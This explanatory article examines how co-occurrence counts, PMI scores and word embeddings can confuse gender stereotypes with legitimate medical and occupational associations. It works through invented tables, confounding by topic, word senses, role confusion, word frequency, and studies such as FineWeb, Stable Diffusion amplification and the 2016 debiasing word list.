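# Telling Gender and Group Stereotypes from Legitimate Medical and Occupational Associations in Text

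## What does a co-occurrence count measure, and when is it called bias?

Language models, which are programs that predict and generate text, learn the regularities in the very large amounts of writing they are trained on. Analysts usually look for bias in text by counting the words that appear near group terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "woman", "he" or "Hispanic". Some of the associations they find are stereotypes, which are generalisations about a group that people apply to its members beyond what the evidence supports, or that demean them. "Woman" near "hysterical" is one example. Other associations, such as "woman" near "pregnancy", come from the meaning of the words or from sound knowledge of a subject. Both kinds of association can have the same count. This causes the most trouble in medicine and occupations, where real differences between groups and prejudices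 about them often involve the same vocabulary.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *The FineWeb Datasets* when they looked for words associated with "man", "woman" and "non-binary" in two corpora (large collections of text). FineWeb holds 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 snapshots of the public web. FineWeb-Edu is the subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that an automatic classifier rated as educational. The team analyzed a random sample of about 10 billion tokens from each. In the FineWeb sample, "woman" was associated with "dating", "love" and "family", and also with "said" and "police". In the FineWeb-Edu sample, it was associated with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". Penedo and colleagues described the FineWeb-Edu associations as less tied to intimacy and "more expected from educational content of history and health".

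"Expected" is a judgement about the world, and nothing in the arithmetic supplies it.

### The FineWeb scores

The procedure uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which measures how specific a word is to a document. The score rises when the word is frequent in that document and falls when it is common across all documents. Penedo and colleagues first listed every word that occurs at least twice in the sample. For each group term, they then collected all the documents that contain it and computed TF-IDF scores for the words in those documents. Next, they subtracted an average from each score, so that a positive result marks a word as more typical of that group term than usual, and extracted the words that scored above zero. They describe the average as one over all the co-occurring words, but the printed figures match a simpler average, the mean of a word's scores for the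 three gender terms.

The differences are small. In the general sample, "dating" scores 0.015 for "woman", 0.009 for "man" and 0.015 for "non-binary". The mean is 0.013, so "woman" and "non-binary" each exceed it by 0.002. "Said" exceeds its mean by more for "woman", 0.004, but it scores 0.022 for both "woman" and "man". It is above the mean only because "said" scores 0.011 in documents that mention "non-binary", which lowers the mean. By comparison, "dating" scores 0.212 for "jewish", 0.069 above the mean for six religious terms, apparently because many web pages advertise dating sites by religion. Penedo and colleagues called the gender associations "not strong". They reported the educational associations in words, without scores, so a reader cannot compare the strength of "woman" with "pregnancy" in the educational sample to that of "woman" with "dating" in the general sample.

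In this procedure, two words co-occur if they appear anywhere in the same document. A long web page might mention a woman in its first paragraph and a man's cancer in its last, and "woman" and "cancer" would still count as a pair. Other researchers count only the words inside a narrower window, a set number of words around a target word. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) used a window of 10 words in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) used 35 tokens in *The Birth of Bias*, to match the length of the text sequences on which they trained their language model. A narrow window mostly captures words in the same phrase or sentence, while a document-wide one also captures words that merely belong to the same topic.

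### The association measures, from one small table

This example uses invented counts to show what the common measures compute. The corpus has 100,000 sentences, and two words co-occur when they appear in the same sentence. The disease word is "lupus", the name of an autoimmune disease, and no sentence contains both "woman" and "man".

| Sentences with | "lupus" | no "lupus" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
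| "woman" | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |
| "man" | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |
| neither | 200 | 69,800 | 70,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The simplest measure is a ratio of conditional probabilities. If 60 of 10,000 sentences containing "woman" mention lupus, and 40 of 20,000 sentences containing "man" do, the probabilities are 0.6% and 0.2%, and the ratio is 3.

P(lupus given woman) / P(lupus given man) = 0.006 / 0.002 = 3

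In this corpus, lupus is three times as likely to appear in a sentence about a woman as in a sentence about a man. The raw counts of 60 and 40 understate the gap because the corpus has twice as many sentences about men as about women.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so if they were independent, and takes the logarithm of the result:

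PMI(woman, lupus) = ln [ P(woman, lupus) / (P(woman) × P(lupus)) ] = ln [ 0.0006 / (0.1 × 0.003) ] = ln 2 = 0.69

PMI(man, lupus) = ln [ 0.0004 / (0.2 × 0.003) ] = ln 0.67 = −0.41

A PMI of zero means that the words are independent. Here "woman" and "lupus" meet twice as often as chance would have it, and "man" and "lupus" two thirds as often. Valentini and colleagues take the difference of the two as their bias score, which comes to 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10. That is the logarithm of 3, so the score is the conditional-probability ratio over again on a logarithmic scale. The general form, for a set of female terms A, a set of male terms B and a word C, is

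Bias(C) = PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = ln [ P(C given A) / P(C given B) ]

P(C), the overall frequency of the word, cancels out of the gap between two PMIs. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) confirm this in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* by showing that the gap's derivative with respect to P(C) is zero. Their derivatives also show that the gap responds to a change in a joint probability in inverse proportion to that probability, so it is unstable for rare pairs. One extra sentence containing a pair moves the gap by ln(5/4), or 0.22, if the pair has been seen four times, and by 0.0025 if it has been seen 400 times. The simple difference between the conditional probabilities, 0.004 in the table, does not have this sensitivity, but it makes almost every association with a rare disease look negligible.

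The later version of *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (Valentini and colleagues, 2023) reports that "nurse" has a score of 1.3172 towards the female terms in English Wikipedia. The score is a natural logarithm, and e to the power 1.3172 is about 3.73, so "nurse" is about 3.73 times as likely to appear near "she", "woman" and similar words as near their male counterparts.

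What Valentini and colleagues add to older uses of PMI is a measure of uncertainty. Most sentences do not mention lupus whoever they are about, and when that is so the probability ratio nearly equals an odds ratio, for which statisticians have a standard error:

ln(odds ratio) = ln [ (60 / 9,940) / (40 / 19,960) ] = ln 3.01 = 1.10

Standard error = √(1/60 + 1/40 + 1/9,940 + 1/19,960) = 0.204

95% interval = 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.204, or about 0.70 to 1.50

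On the ratio scale, the interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.5. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two small cells, 60 and 40. A zero in either cell would leave the logarithm undefined, so Valentini and colleagues add a small value to every count. They use the same formula but count word positions near the group terms, whereas this table counts sentences.

An interval that excludes zero makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference in rates, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to matter. With a million co-occurrences in each of the two cells, the standard error would fall to about 0.0014, and a one per cent difference between the rates would be seven standard errors from zero. The formula also treats every co-occurrence as an independent draw, which is wrong for web text because sites copy one another and fill templates. Penedo and colleagues removed near-duplicates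 within each of FineWeb's 96 snapshots but not across them, because this produced better models, so a page that stayed online for years may contribute its word pairs many times.

### The two directions of a conditional probability

P(lupus given woman) is the share of sentences about women that mention lupus. In the table, it is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. P(woman given lupus) is the share of sentences about lupus that mention a woman, which is 60 in 300, or 20%. That share rises to 60% if we leave out the lupus sentences that mention neither sex.

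Bayes' rule connects the two comparisons between women and men:

P(lupus given woman) / P(lupus given man) = [ P(woman given lupus) / P(man given lupus) ] × [ P(man) / P(woman) ]

With the numbers in the table, 3 = 1.5 × 2. The factor of 2 arises only because "man" is twice as common as "woman" in the corpus, and it can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 30 sentences, instead of 60, contained both "woman" and "lupus". The rate would be 0.3% for women and 0.2% for men, so an analyst using the PMI-based score would put lupus on the female side. But men would account for 40 of the 70 gendered mentions, or 57%, so an analyst using shares would put it on the male side, even though both had counted correctly. The case is plausible, since Penedo and colleagues found "man" much more often than "woman" in their samples.

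The PMI-based score uses the probability of the word given the group. The FineWeb procedure does roughly the same, since it starts from the documents that contain a group term. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, instead estimate the probability of the gender given the occupation. They took a set of 2.1 million instructions and responses that the Allen Institute for AI had used to fine-tune its OLMo 3 language model, found the passages that mention each of 15 occupations, and had a classifier label each mention as male or female. Most of the occupations came out predominantly male, even though the corpus as a whole contains 7.7% more female-coded than male-coded words.

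Outside statistics also have a direction. The share of women among nurses is the probability of the group given the job, while the prevalence of lupus among women, meaning the share who have it at a given time, is the probability of the disease given the group. A fair comparison with text has to use the same direction as the statistic. Within one corpus, both directions rank occupations in the same order from most male to most female, because the factor P(man)/P(woman) is the same for every occupation. But the two directions have different neutral points. A PMI-based score of zero means that half of a job's gendered mentions are of women only if female and male terms are equally common.

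### How word embeddings inherit the counts

Many studies of bias use word embeddings instead of raw counts. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, with 300 numbers per word in the experiments of Valentini and colleagues. A program learns the list from the words that appear nearby in a corpus. The skip-gram method predicts each word's neighbours from that word's current numbers and corrects the numbers after every error; the GloVe method fits the numbers to a table of co-occurrence counts. Both methods give similar lists to words with similar neighbours. If "lupus" shares more of its neighbours with "she" than with "he", its list moves closer to the list for "she". The analyst measures how close two lists are by their cosine, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual bias score is a word's average cosine with female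 terms minus its average cosine with male terms, divided by a standard deviation. Language models also first convert each token into such a list, so co-occurrence counts can influence them too.

Embeddings and counts generally produce similar results. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares the gender scores of occupations in Wikipedia with the percentage of women in each job according to US labour statistics. The correlation is 0.69 for the PMI-based score and 0.70 for both skip-gram and GloVe.

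PMI-based and embedding-based scores can disagree on single words because embeddings also capture indirect association. Two words that never appear together can still have similar embeddings if they appear near the same other words. In a corpus of film and television subtitles, "evil" appears more often near male terms than near female ones, so the PMI-based score puts it on the male side, but an embedding-based score puts it on the female side. Valentini and colleagues could not trace that result to any particular pattern in the text. Indirect association is useful when data are sparse, since an embedding can draw on evidence from synonyms. In Wikipedia, a direct count of the rare word "nourish" gave no significant association, while the more common "nurture" gave a usable estimate. The "nourish" count alone was not enough to tell whether the association was absent or there were too few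 data. Van der Wal and colleagues trained a small language model on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and found that PMI in the corpus only partly predicted the gender associations in the model's embeddings. They concluded that the model was using patterns that PMI does not capture.

### Three claims in the word "biased"

In published work, a writer who calls an association biased may mean that it is uneven, that it departs from some norm, or that it does harm. Writers often don't specify which meaning they intend.

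The formulas measure unevenness. Valentini and colleagues call any non-zero difference between the two PMIs a bias, and their null hypothesis, "absence of bias", is that a word appears at the same rate near female and male terms. By this definition, "pregnancy" is biased towards women in any corpus where it appears more often near "she" than near "he". A count with its confidence interval is enough to establish bias in this sense for the corpus, group terms and window the analyst chose.

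Calling a count biased requires a norm to compare it with. Van der Wal and colleagues define bias as a systematic deviation from a norm, and their norm for occupations is that the association should be equally strong for both genders. Gadhia and colleagues compare the genders that a language model assigns to fictional workers with the actual share of women in each occupation in the United States. The same counts can be biased towards women under one of these standards and against them under the other. In the invented table, women have 60% of the gendered mentions of lupus, which is too many if the norm is an even split. If nine in ten patients were women, and the norm were to match the patients, 60% would be too few.

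Researchers often call an association biased without stating the norm they are judging it against. In FineWeb, the word "young" is associated with both "women" and "school", in each case by 0.003 more than the average. Penedo and colleagues connect the link with "women" to "problematic tendencies" to infantilise women, and call the link with "school" expected. Both readings are sensible, but they depend on what the team knows about schools and sexism, because the two scores alone give no reason to treat the words differently. The same is true of "dating" and "pregnancy". The lists don't show whether the educational sample contains less stereotyping than the general one or just more pages on health. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, therefore search for group terms and then classify regard,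 meaning whether a passage portrays the group positively, negatively or neutrally.

A co-occurrence count cannot show harm by itself, because harm depends on how someone uses the text or a model trained on it. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of a translation system that turns every doctor into a man and every nurse into a woman. That would be a representational harm, which means depicting a group in a demeaning or distorted way. An allocational harm would be giving the group less of something, such as treatment or job offers. In *Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis on bias in language models, Van der Wal (2026) argues that a model contains the associations, while the harm arises in relation to particular users, tasks and settings. Van der Wal nevertheless defines model bias as a hidden property that appears in, or helps to predict, unfair or discriminatory treatment. A model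 that associated "lupus" more closely with women than with men would be biased under the 2022 definition. Under the 2026 definition, it would be biased only if the association led to unfair treatment or helped to predict it, which an analyst cannot establish from the corpus alone.

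## Why do ordinary medical and job words look gendered in the counts?

The word "chronic" can get a female score if a corpus mentions women more often in articles about health, even though its meaning has nothing to do with gender and writers may use it the same way for women and men. Other ordinary words get misleading scores because one spelling covers two meanings, because the woman in the sentence is the patient and not the doctor, or because writers mention gender only when it surprises them. Scores for very rare and very common words can also be wrong for purely statistical reasons.

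### Topic mix

Suppose "chronic" appears in 10% of health documents and 1% of all other documents, whichever gender the document mentions. Suppose also that 40% of the documents containing "woman" are about health, against 10% of those containing "man". Then:

P(chronic given woman) = 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

P(chronic given man) = 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%

The ratio is 2.4, which gives a PMI-based score of 0.88 towards women. Yet the ratio is exactly 1 both within the health documents and within the others. A larger corpus with the same mix of topics would only narrow the confidence interval around 2.4.

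Real corpora also have uneven mixes of topics, though perhaps milder ones. *Gender Bias in the News* (Rao and Taboada, 2021) found that healthcare, lifestyle and entertainment are prominent in Canadian news articles that quote more women than men. *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (Habereder, Kneib and colleagues, 2026) analyzed Canadian articles from 2019 to 2024 and found that women's share of quotes depended more on an article's topic than on the region it covered. Women's share averaged 31% in a group of coverage dominated by healthcare and culture, and 25% in a much larger group with most of the other coverage. If women's share were 31% for health and 25% for everything else, and 10% of men's quotes were about health, then about 13% of women's quotes would be about health. The ratio for "chronic" would be 1.14, well below 2.4. That distortion is small, but the gender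 differences the FineWeb team reported were small too.

Sport has the same effect on occupational words. The words that most distinguish men's biographies from women's on Wikipedia include "season", "League" and "club", because Wikipedia has more articles about male athletes. Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, removed this effect by matching articles. They started with 444,045 articles about living people and paired each woman's article with the man's article that shared the most category labels, such as nationality and occupation, with rare labels counting for more than common ones like "Living people". They dropped pairs with fewer than two labels in common. After matching, "himself" and "wife" replaced the sports terms at the top of the men's list. "Actress" left the top of the women's list, but "husband" stayed.

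Matching can also uncover a difference. Before it, articles about Asian Americans looked longer than the comparison articles, at 738 words against 711. Against matched articles they were shorter, at 792 words against 854. (The averages differ because the team discarded poor matches.)

A simpler control is to calculate the rates as if both groups had the same topic mix. If health made up a quarter of each group's documents, "chronic" would appear in 3.25% of each group's documents. The analyst has to state the assumed mix because it can change the result. If "chronic" appeared in 12% of women's health documents and 10% of men's, the adjusted ratio would be 1.17 under the women's topic mix and 1.11 under the men's.

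### When the topic mix is itself the bias

The main objection to these controls is that prejudice may have produced the mix of topics and roles. If journalists write about women as patients and about men as surgeons and health ministers, an analyst who holds topic or role constant removes the pattern a critic would point to. In statistical terms, topic is a confounder if it differs between the groups for reasons unrelated to how writers treat gender, and a mediator if it is one of the ways writers treat the genders differently. Adjusting for a mediator hides part of the effect. Field and colleagues chose to match because Wikipedia editors do not leave out women's football achievements, but they added that the gender imbalance in sport and editors' readiness to treat footballers as notable deserve separate study.

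How much of a gender gap a control hides depends on how finely the analyst divides the text. *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023) covers only the pandemic and reports that women made up 24% of the mentions of experts whose gender was known. Yet women made up at least half of the relevant fields, including epidemiology and public health. Because all the coverage shares a topic, controlling for topic leaves this gap unchanged, and the analyst would remove it only by also matching people on whether they appear as experts.

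Deciding which passages belong to a topic takes judgement because the choice can change the result. *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* (2021) reports that Wikipedia editors mix events from women's personal lives, such as marriages, into the sections on their careers. An analyst who compares men's and women's career sections will find more marriage words in the women's sections and can rightly call that an editorial habit, but will miss it if software first moves those passages to a "family" topic.

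Controlling for topic is right when the question is whether writers describe women and men differently in the same situation. It is also right when the mix of topics comes from how someone assembled the corpus, for instance by adding a large archive of obstetrics papers. Analysts should report both the overall and the within-topic ratio when they want to know what a corpus contains or what a model might learn from it, because a model trains on the unadjusted text. They should also report both when nobody knows why the mix is uneven. For "chronic", they would report the overall ratio of 2.4, the within-topic ratio of 1, and the shares of health documents, 40% and 10%, that account for the difference.

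### Words with several senses

"Labour" can mean childbirth or work. In a corpus with equal numbers of sentences about women and about men, "labour" might appear in 100 of the women's sentences and 50 of the men's, a ratio of 2. If 60 of those women's sentences and 5 of the men's are about childbirth, "labour" means work in 40 of the women's sentences and 45 of the men's, so that sense is slightly more common in sentences about men. "Nurse" is a job, but as a verb it can mean to breastfeed. "White" in "white blood cells" is a colour, but a program that counts racial terms would record a link between white people and leukaemia.

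*Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala, 2022) measured the effect with sense embeddings, which give each meaning of a word its own list of numbers. The team tested six job words that are also verbs: "engineer", "carpenter", "guide", "mentor", "judge" and "nurse". On their scale, where zero is unbiased, one set of embeddings scored 0.39 for the nouns and 0.26 for the verbs. When they averaged all the senses of each word, as an ordinary word embedding roughly does, the score was 0.34 for both. The average therefore understated the bias in the job and overstated it in the activity. For "black", the same embeddings scored 4.64 for the racial sense and 1.64 for the colour, while the average scored 5.36 for both.

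The pattern was less regular in BERT, a language model that represents each word with numbers that depend on the sentence around it. Its smaller version scored 10.42 for the nouns and 12.89 for the verbs. Some of the test sentences are also doubtful. One pair contrasts "she" and "he" in a sentence about making milk to nurse a crying baby, and the test counts a preference for "she" as a stereotype, although the link is mostly biological. A person or program needs the original sentence to tell a word's senses apart, and a table of counts doesn't include it.

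### Confusion of roles

In "she called her obstetrician", the woman is the patient. Since nearly all of an obstetrician's patients are women, "obstetrician" would lean female in the counts even if every obstetrician were a man. In "he thanked his secretary", the counts link "he" to a job that someone else holds. A sentence about a mother bringing her son to an asthma clinic adds to the association between "mother" and "asthma", even though the son is the patient. Counting within a narrower window of words does not solve the problem, because "her" and "obstetrician" are adjacent.

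Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, cite a translation error that involves the same ambiguity. The Spanish translation of "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure" made the doctor a man, although "her" refers to the doctor. A co-occurrence count of the English sentence would pair "her" with both "doctor" and "nurse".

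Captions cause the same confusion, because a caption describes the whole image and a word like "surgeon" may refer to anyone in it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a very large collection of web images and found both women and men in 17% of the images with people. To measure which words go with which gender, they used just the images that showed only women or only men. Text can rarely be separated this cleanly, but software can sometimes identify a person's role in it. *The Gender Gap Tracker*, a monitor of Canadian news, keeps separate counts of the people articles quote and the people they only mention.

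### Naming a group when it is unexpected

By the usual account, people say "male nurse" and "female carpenter" more readily than "female nurse" and "male carpenter". Doctors also speak of "male breast cancer", while "breast cancer" alone usually suggests a woman. If writers state gender more often for the rarer group, the counts will exaggerate how common that group is.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found gender information in the captions of 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. If 100 of 1,000 mechanics were women, captions would identify the gender of 68 women and 270 men. An analyst who counted only those captions would put the share of women at about 20%, twice the true figure. Across the 62 occupations in the study, captions mentioned women's gender less often in jobs where women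 were more common (a correlation of −0.458).

*Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) found little correlation between how far one gender dominates a job and how often writers mention gender. The title refers to the finding that people mention a banana's colour when it is blue but not when it is yellow. By the same logic, writers would mention gender most in jobs that one gender dominates, where an exception is most surprising. The study searched Reddit comments and Wikipedia for 37 job nouns with an adjective such as "male" or "female" attached, and the correlation was 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, mentions of gender were more closely related to the share of women in the job. That correlation was about 0.5, and both "female" and "male" became more common as the share rose. The effect was very small on Wikipedia.

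The two studies may disagree partly because Seshadri and colleagues treated first names as gender information, while Ju and colleagues counted only adjectives that modify the job noun. The content also differed. In the Reddit comments that Ju and colleagues read, most of the examples with jobs dominated by women, such as "female nurse" or "male nurse", contained derogatory or sexual material. "Male" next to "nurse" may therefore reflect surprise, contempt or a discussion of gender balance at work, so one correction factor may not suit every job and corpus.

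Other studies suggest that writers treat some groups as the default and leave them unnamed. *Uncovering Gender Bias in Media Coverage of Politicians with Machine Learning* (2020) found that news about government ministers used "female" in connection with women more than five times as often as "male" in connection with men. But only 23% of the uses of "female" referred to the minister's own gender, and another 20% came from discussions of gender equality policy. Field and colleagues found the same pattern with race. Barack Obama's Wikipedia article was labeled "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's was labeled "Governors of Texas", with no mention of race. Counts of "white" near a job title therefore miss most white office-holders.

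Bailey and colleagues found that, in embeddings from 630 billion words of web text, words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", were closer to words for men than to words for women. English writers have also long used "he" for a person of unknown gender, as in "a doctor should listen to his patients", which adds to the male counts even when the writer doesn't mean a man. But the team's result did not change when they removed "he" and similar words. A job word may therefore lean male partly because writers talk about people in general much as they talk about men.

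### Apparent amplification in an image generator

Seshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether a model exaggerates the gender imbalances in its training data. They studied Stable Diffusion, which draws an image from a written description, or prompt, and which learned from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. For each of the 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with a sample of 500 training images whose captions mention the job. An automatic classifier labelled each face as female or male, and the team kept only images with a single face about which the classifier was at least 90% certain. They defined amplification as the extra distance from an even split:

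Amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

In one example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification is 15 percentage points. But the prompts do not mention gender, while many of the training captions do. Women make up 40% of the engineers whose captions mention gender and 10% of those whose captions do not. There is no amplification when the generated images are compared only with training images whose captions don't mention gender, since women make up 10% of both.

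The team then repeated the comparison for all the occupations, choosing captions that were more and more like the prompts. They left out any job that leaned female in one set of images and male in the other.

| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender information | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
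| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. Choosing similar captions also reduced the confusion between word senses. For "president", the model mostly drew national leaders, while the full set of captions included the heads of a business association and of a basketball team's operations. The most similar captions, like the model's images, were mainly about national leaders.

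When the team used the training captions themselves as prompts, the average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the problem because some captions specify a gender, and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender information, the average was 2.05 points, which is a fairer measure and still small.

Wording does not explain all of the amplification. With both restrictions in place, amplification fell from 10.24 to 1.11 points for the "photo of the face" prompt, but only from 17.57 to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The study also cannot isolate the contribution of its classifier, CLIP, because CLIP's text component is also part of Stable Diffusion and its training data are not public. Someone who types "engineer" still gets women in one image out of ten, but the study changes the explanation for the skew, much of which was already present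 in the captions that don't mention gender.

Later work that did not repeat the caption matching also supports the link between data and model. Girrbach and colleagues compared the images they had labelled from LAION-400M with the output of two early versions of Stable Diffusion for a large set of social roles and occupations. Those versions learned from parts of a larger LAION collection, which the team expected to have a similar mix of content. A straight-line fit on the share of women in the LAION-400M images explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated images. This shows that simple co-occurrence predicts much of a model's behaviour, but not whether the model amplifies the imbalance in its data, because the points could lie close to a line that is steeper than one-to-one.

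Two other studies compare generated images with the American workforce. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that models almost always overstated men's share of jobs held mostly by men. In jobs held mostly by women, the Flux models usually overstated women's share and the Stable Diffusion models usually understated it. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that, in four versions of Stable Diffusion, women's share of the images was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the jobs. These gaps are compatible with the small amplification that Seshadri and colleagues found, because a model can reproduce its training images faithfully when those images already show too few women.

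### Rare words and very frequent words

Gender bias scores can depend on how often a word occurs, a problem that would remain even if topics, senses and roles were sorted perfectly. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) trained embeddings on the 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and grouped the vocabulary by word frequency. Very frequent words leaned male on average with both skip-gram and GloVe, and rare words leaned female with GloVe.

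Common words might actually appear more often near male words, so the team ran a control. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order, five times over, and trained new embeddings on the results. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so any remaining gender association had to be spurious. Frequent words still leaned male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words also still leaned female. The team attributes this to embeddings encoding a word's frequency along with its meaning. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, so frequent words end up closer to the male terms.

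The PMI-based score showed no clear trend with frequency in the shuffled text, only a slight male lean throughout, but it is noisy for less frequent words. Female terms make up about 0.5% of the words in this corpus and male terms about 1.5%. A word that occurs 100 times has at most 2,000 neighbours within ten words on either side, so chance would put about 10 female and 29 male terms among them. The standard error of the log ratio is then √(1/10 + 1/29) = 0.37, and a word with no gender association could easily score between half and twice the neutral ratio. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the range is about 7% either way. More than half of the 222,144 words in the team's vocabulary occur between 100 and 316 times.

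Many names of diseases and specialist jobs are rare, so their PMI-based scores have wide confidence intervals. Words such as "doctor" and "manager" are common enough to count reliably, but an embedding may shift their scores towards male. Embedding scores still track the share of women in American jobs about as well as PMI does. The distortion matters most when an analyst compares a common word with a rare one, such as "doctor" with "phlebotomist" (someone who draws blood).

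Word frequency cannot explain every association with men. Valentini and colleagues blame an imbalance in how often words for men and women appear, but in Bailey and colleagues' web corpus, words for men were not significantly more frequent. Bailey and colleagues still found "people" close to "men" in that corpus, and they found the same closeness in embeddings from biomedical research and clinical notes.

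Researchers have since proposed several fixes. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that many tests rely on lists of 5 to 50 words and lack neutral words for comparison. It recommends adding neutral words and reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single average. Cosine scores are also flawed because embeddings tend to crowd into a few directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes a transformation that spreads them out before the test.

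Checking word frequency is now standard too. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether 12 language models associate abstract words with men and concrete words with women. The association kept its direction in 11 of the 12 after the analysis controlled for each word's frequency, length, number of meanings and part of speech. It also appeared in 11 of the 12 in an analysis of only the rarest fifth of the words.

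## Which words are tied to a gender by definition or biology?

"Grandmother" would appear near "she" more often than near "he" even in a balanced corpus, because a grandmother is a woman. The oldest rule for sorting associations exempts words whose meaning includes a gender and treats all others as words that should be neutral. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) turned this rule into a procedure for word embeddings in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, and researchers still use their data. The rule works well for family words and royal titles but less well in medicine, where a disease can occur almost exclusively in one sex even though its definition doesn't mention sex.

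### The 2016 word list

The team began with 26,377 of the most common words and phrases in a public embedding of 3 million from Google News. They looked these up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and picked out those whose definition contained a word such as "female", "man" or "husband". They then checked the results by hand, because a definition can mention a sex even when the word isn't specific to that sex. The definition of "mating", for example, mentions a female. When in doubt, they called a word neutral, so "vest" counted as neutral although WordNet defines it as a men's undergarment.

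This left 218 gender-specific words. Most are words like "aunt", "king" and "congresswoman". The medical ones include "prostate cancer", "ovarian cancer", "uterus", "menopause", "testosterone", "estrogen", "obstetrics" and "viagra". "Breast cancer", "midwife" and "nurse" are missing, and so is "pregnancy", which is hard to explain under any reading of the rule. Some of the included words are odd, such as "deer", "feminism" and "barbershop". Bolukbasi and colleagues admitted that the choice was subjective. They pointed out that men have some estrogen and that some women have beards, yet both "estrogen" and "beard" are on the list.

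The team trained a classifier to tell the 218 words from the others and ran it on the rest of the 3 million words, which brought the list to 6,449. In tests on the smaller vocabulary, the classifier's F-score was 0.63 out of 1. The F-score combines the share of flagged words that belong on the list with the share of the list that the classifier finds. The classifier was right well over 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence of its quality because labeling every word neutral would have been right 99.2% of the time.

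### How the procedure removes gender

The next step was to find a "gender direction" in the embedding. The team took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair, and calculated the single direction that best summarises the ten differences. Every word has a component in this direction, which is large for "queen" and small for "table". For each word that is not on the exempt list, the procedure subtracts that component and rescales what is left to length 1:

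new vector = (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

Here w is the word's list of numbers and w_g is its gender component. Suppose each word had two numbers, the first for gender and the second for everything else, and "nurse" were (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the gender component gives (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1). "Grandmother" keeps its first number because it is on the list of gender-specific words. A further step makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" symmetrical, so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

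### The crowd test

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether people saw the embedding's associations as stereotypes. A program searched for pairs of words that differ in roughly the way "she" differs from "he". For each of the top 150 pairs, ten U.S. crowd workers judged whether it was an appropriate analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The paper reports that at least five of the ten workers called 72 of the pairs appropriate and 29 stereotyped, but the ratings in its appendix produce those totals only with a threshold of six. With a threshold of five, 74 pairs would count as appropriate and 38 as stereotyped, which is almost a third more stereotypes than the paper reports.

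The medical pairs show where people agreed:

| Pair (she : he) | Workers who called it appropriate | Workers who called it stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| ovarian cancer : prostate cancer | 10 | 0 |
| estrogen : testosterone | 9 | 2 |
| breast cancer : lymphoma | 3 | 2 |
| hysterical : comical | 0 | 2 |
| registered nurse : physician | 1 | 9 |
| midwife : doctor | 1 | 10 |

The workers' instructions gave "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women as an example of a stereotype, so the votes in the last two rows partly measure whether workers had read the instructions. The count for "hysterical" may be low because workers took the word to mean "very funny", a meaning that "comical" suggests.

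After the procedure, the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%. Much of that drop is automatic, because two neutralised words no longer differ in the gender direction and the program therefore cannot pair them. All nine remaining stereotyped pairs contain at least one word from the exempt list, as in "hostess : bartender", "diva : superstar" and "maid : housekeeper".

### What later work found

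The analogies that made the 2016 paper famous are weak evidence. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code prevents the program from returning a word from the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to…", it could not answer "doctor" and returned "gynecologist". Without this restriction, it returned "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" where it had earlier given "homemaker". The 2016 team's own formula still matched "she" with "nurse" without the restriction. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to find them.

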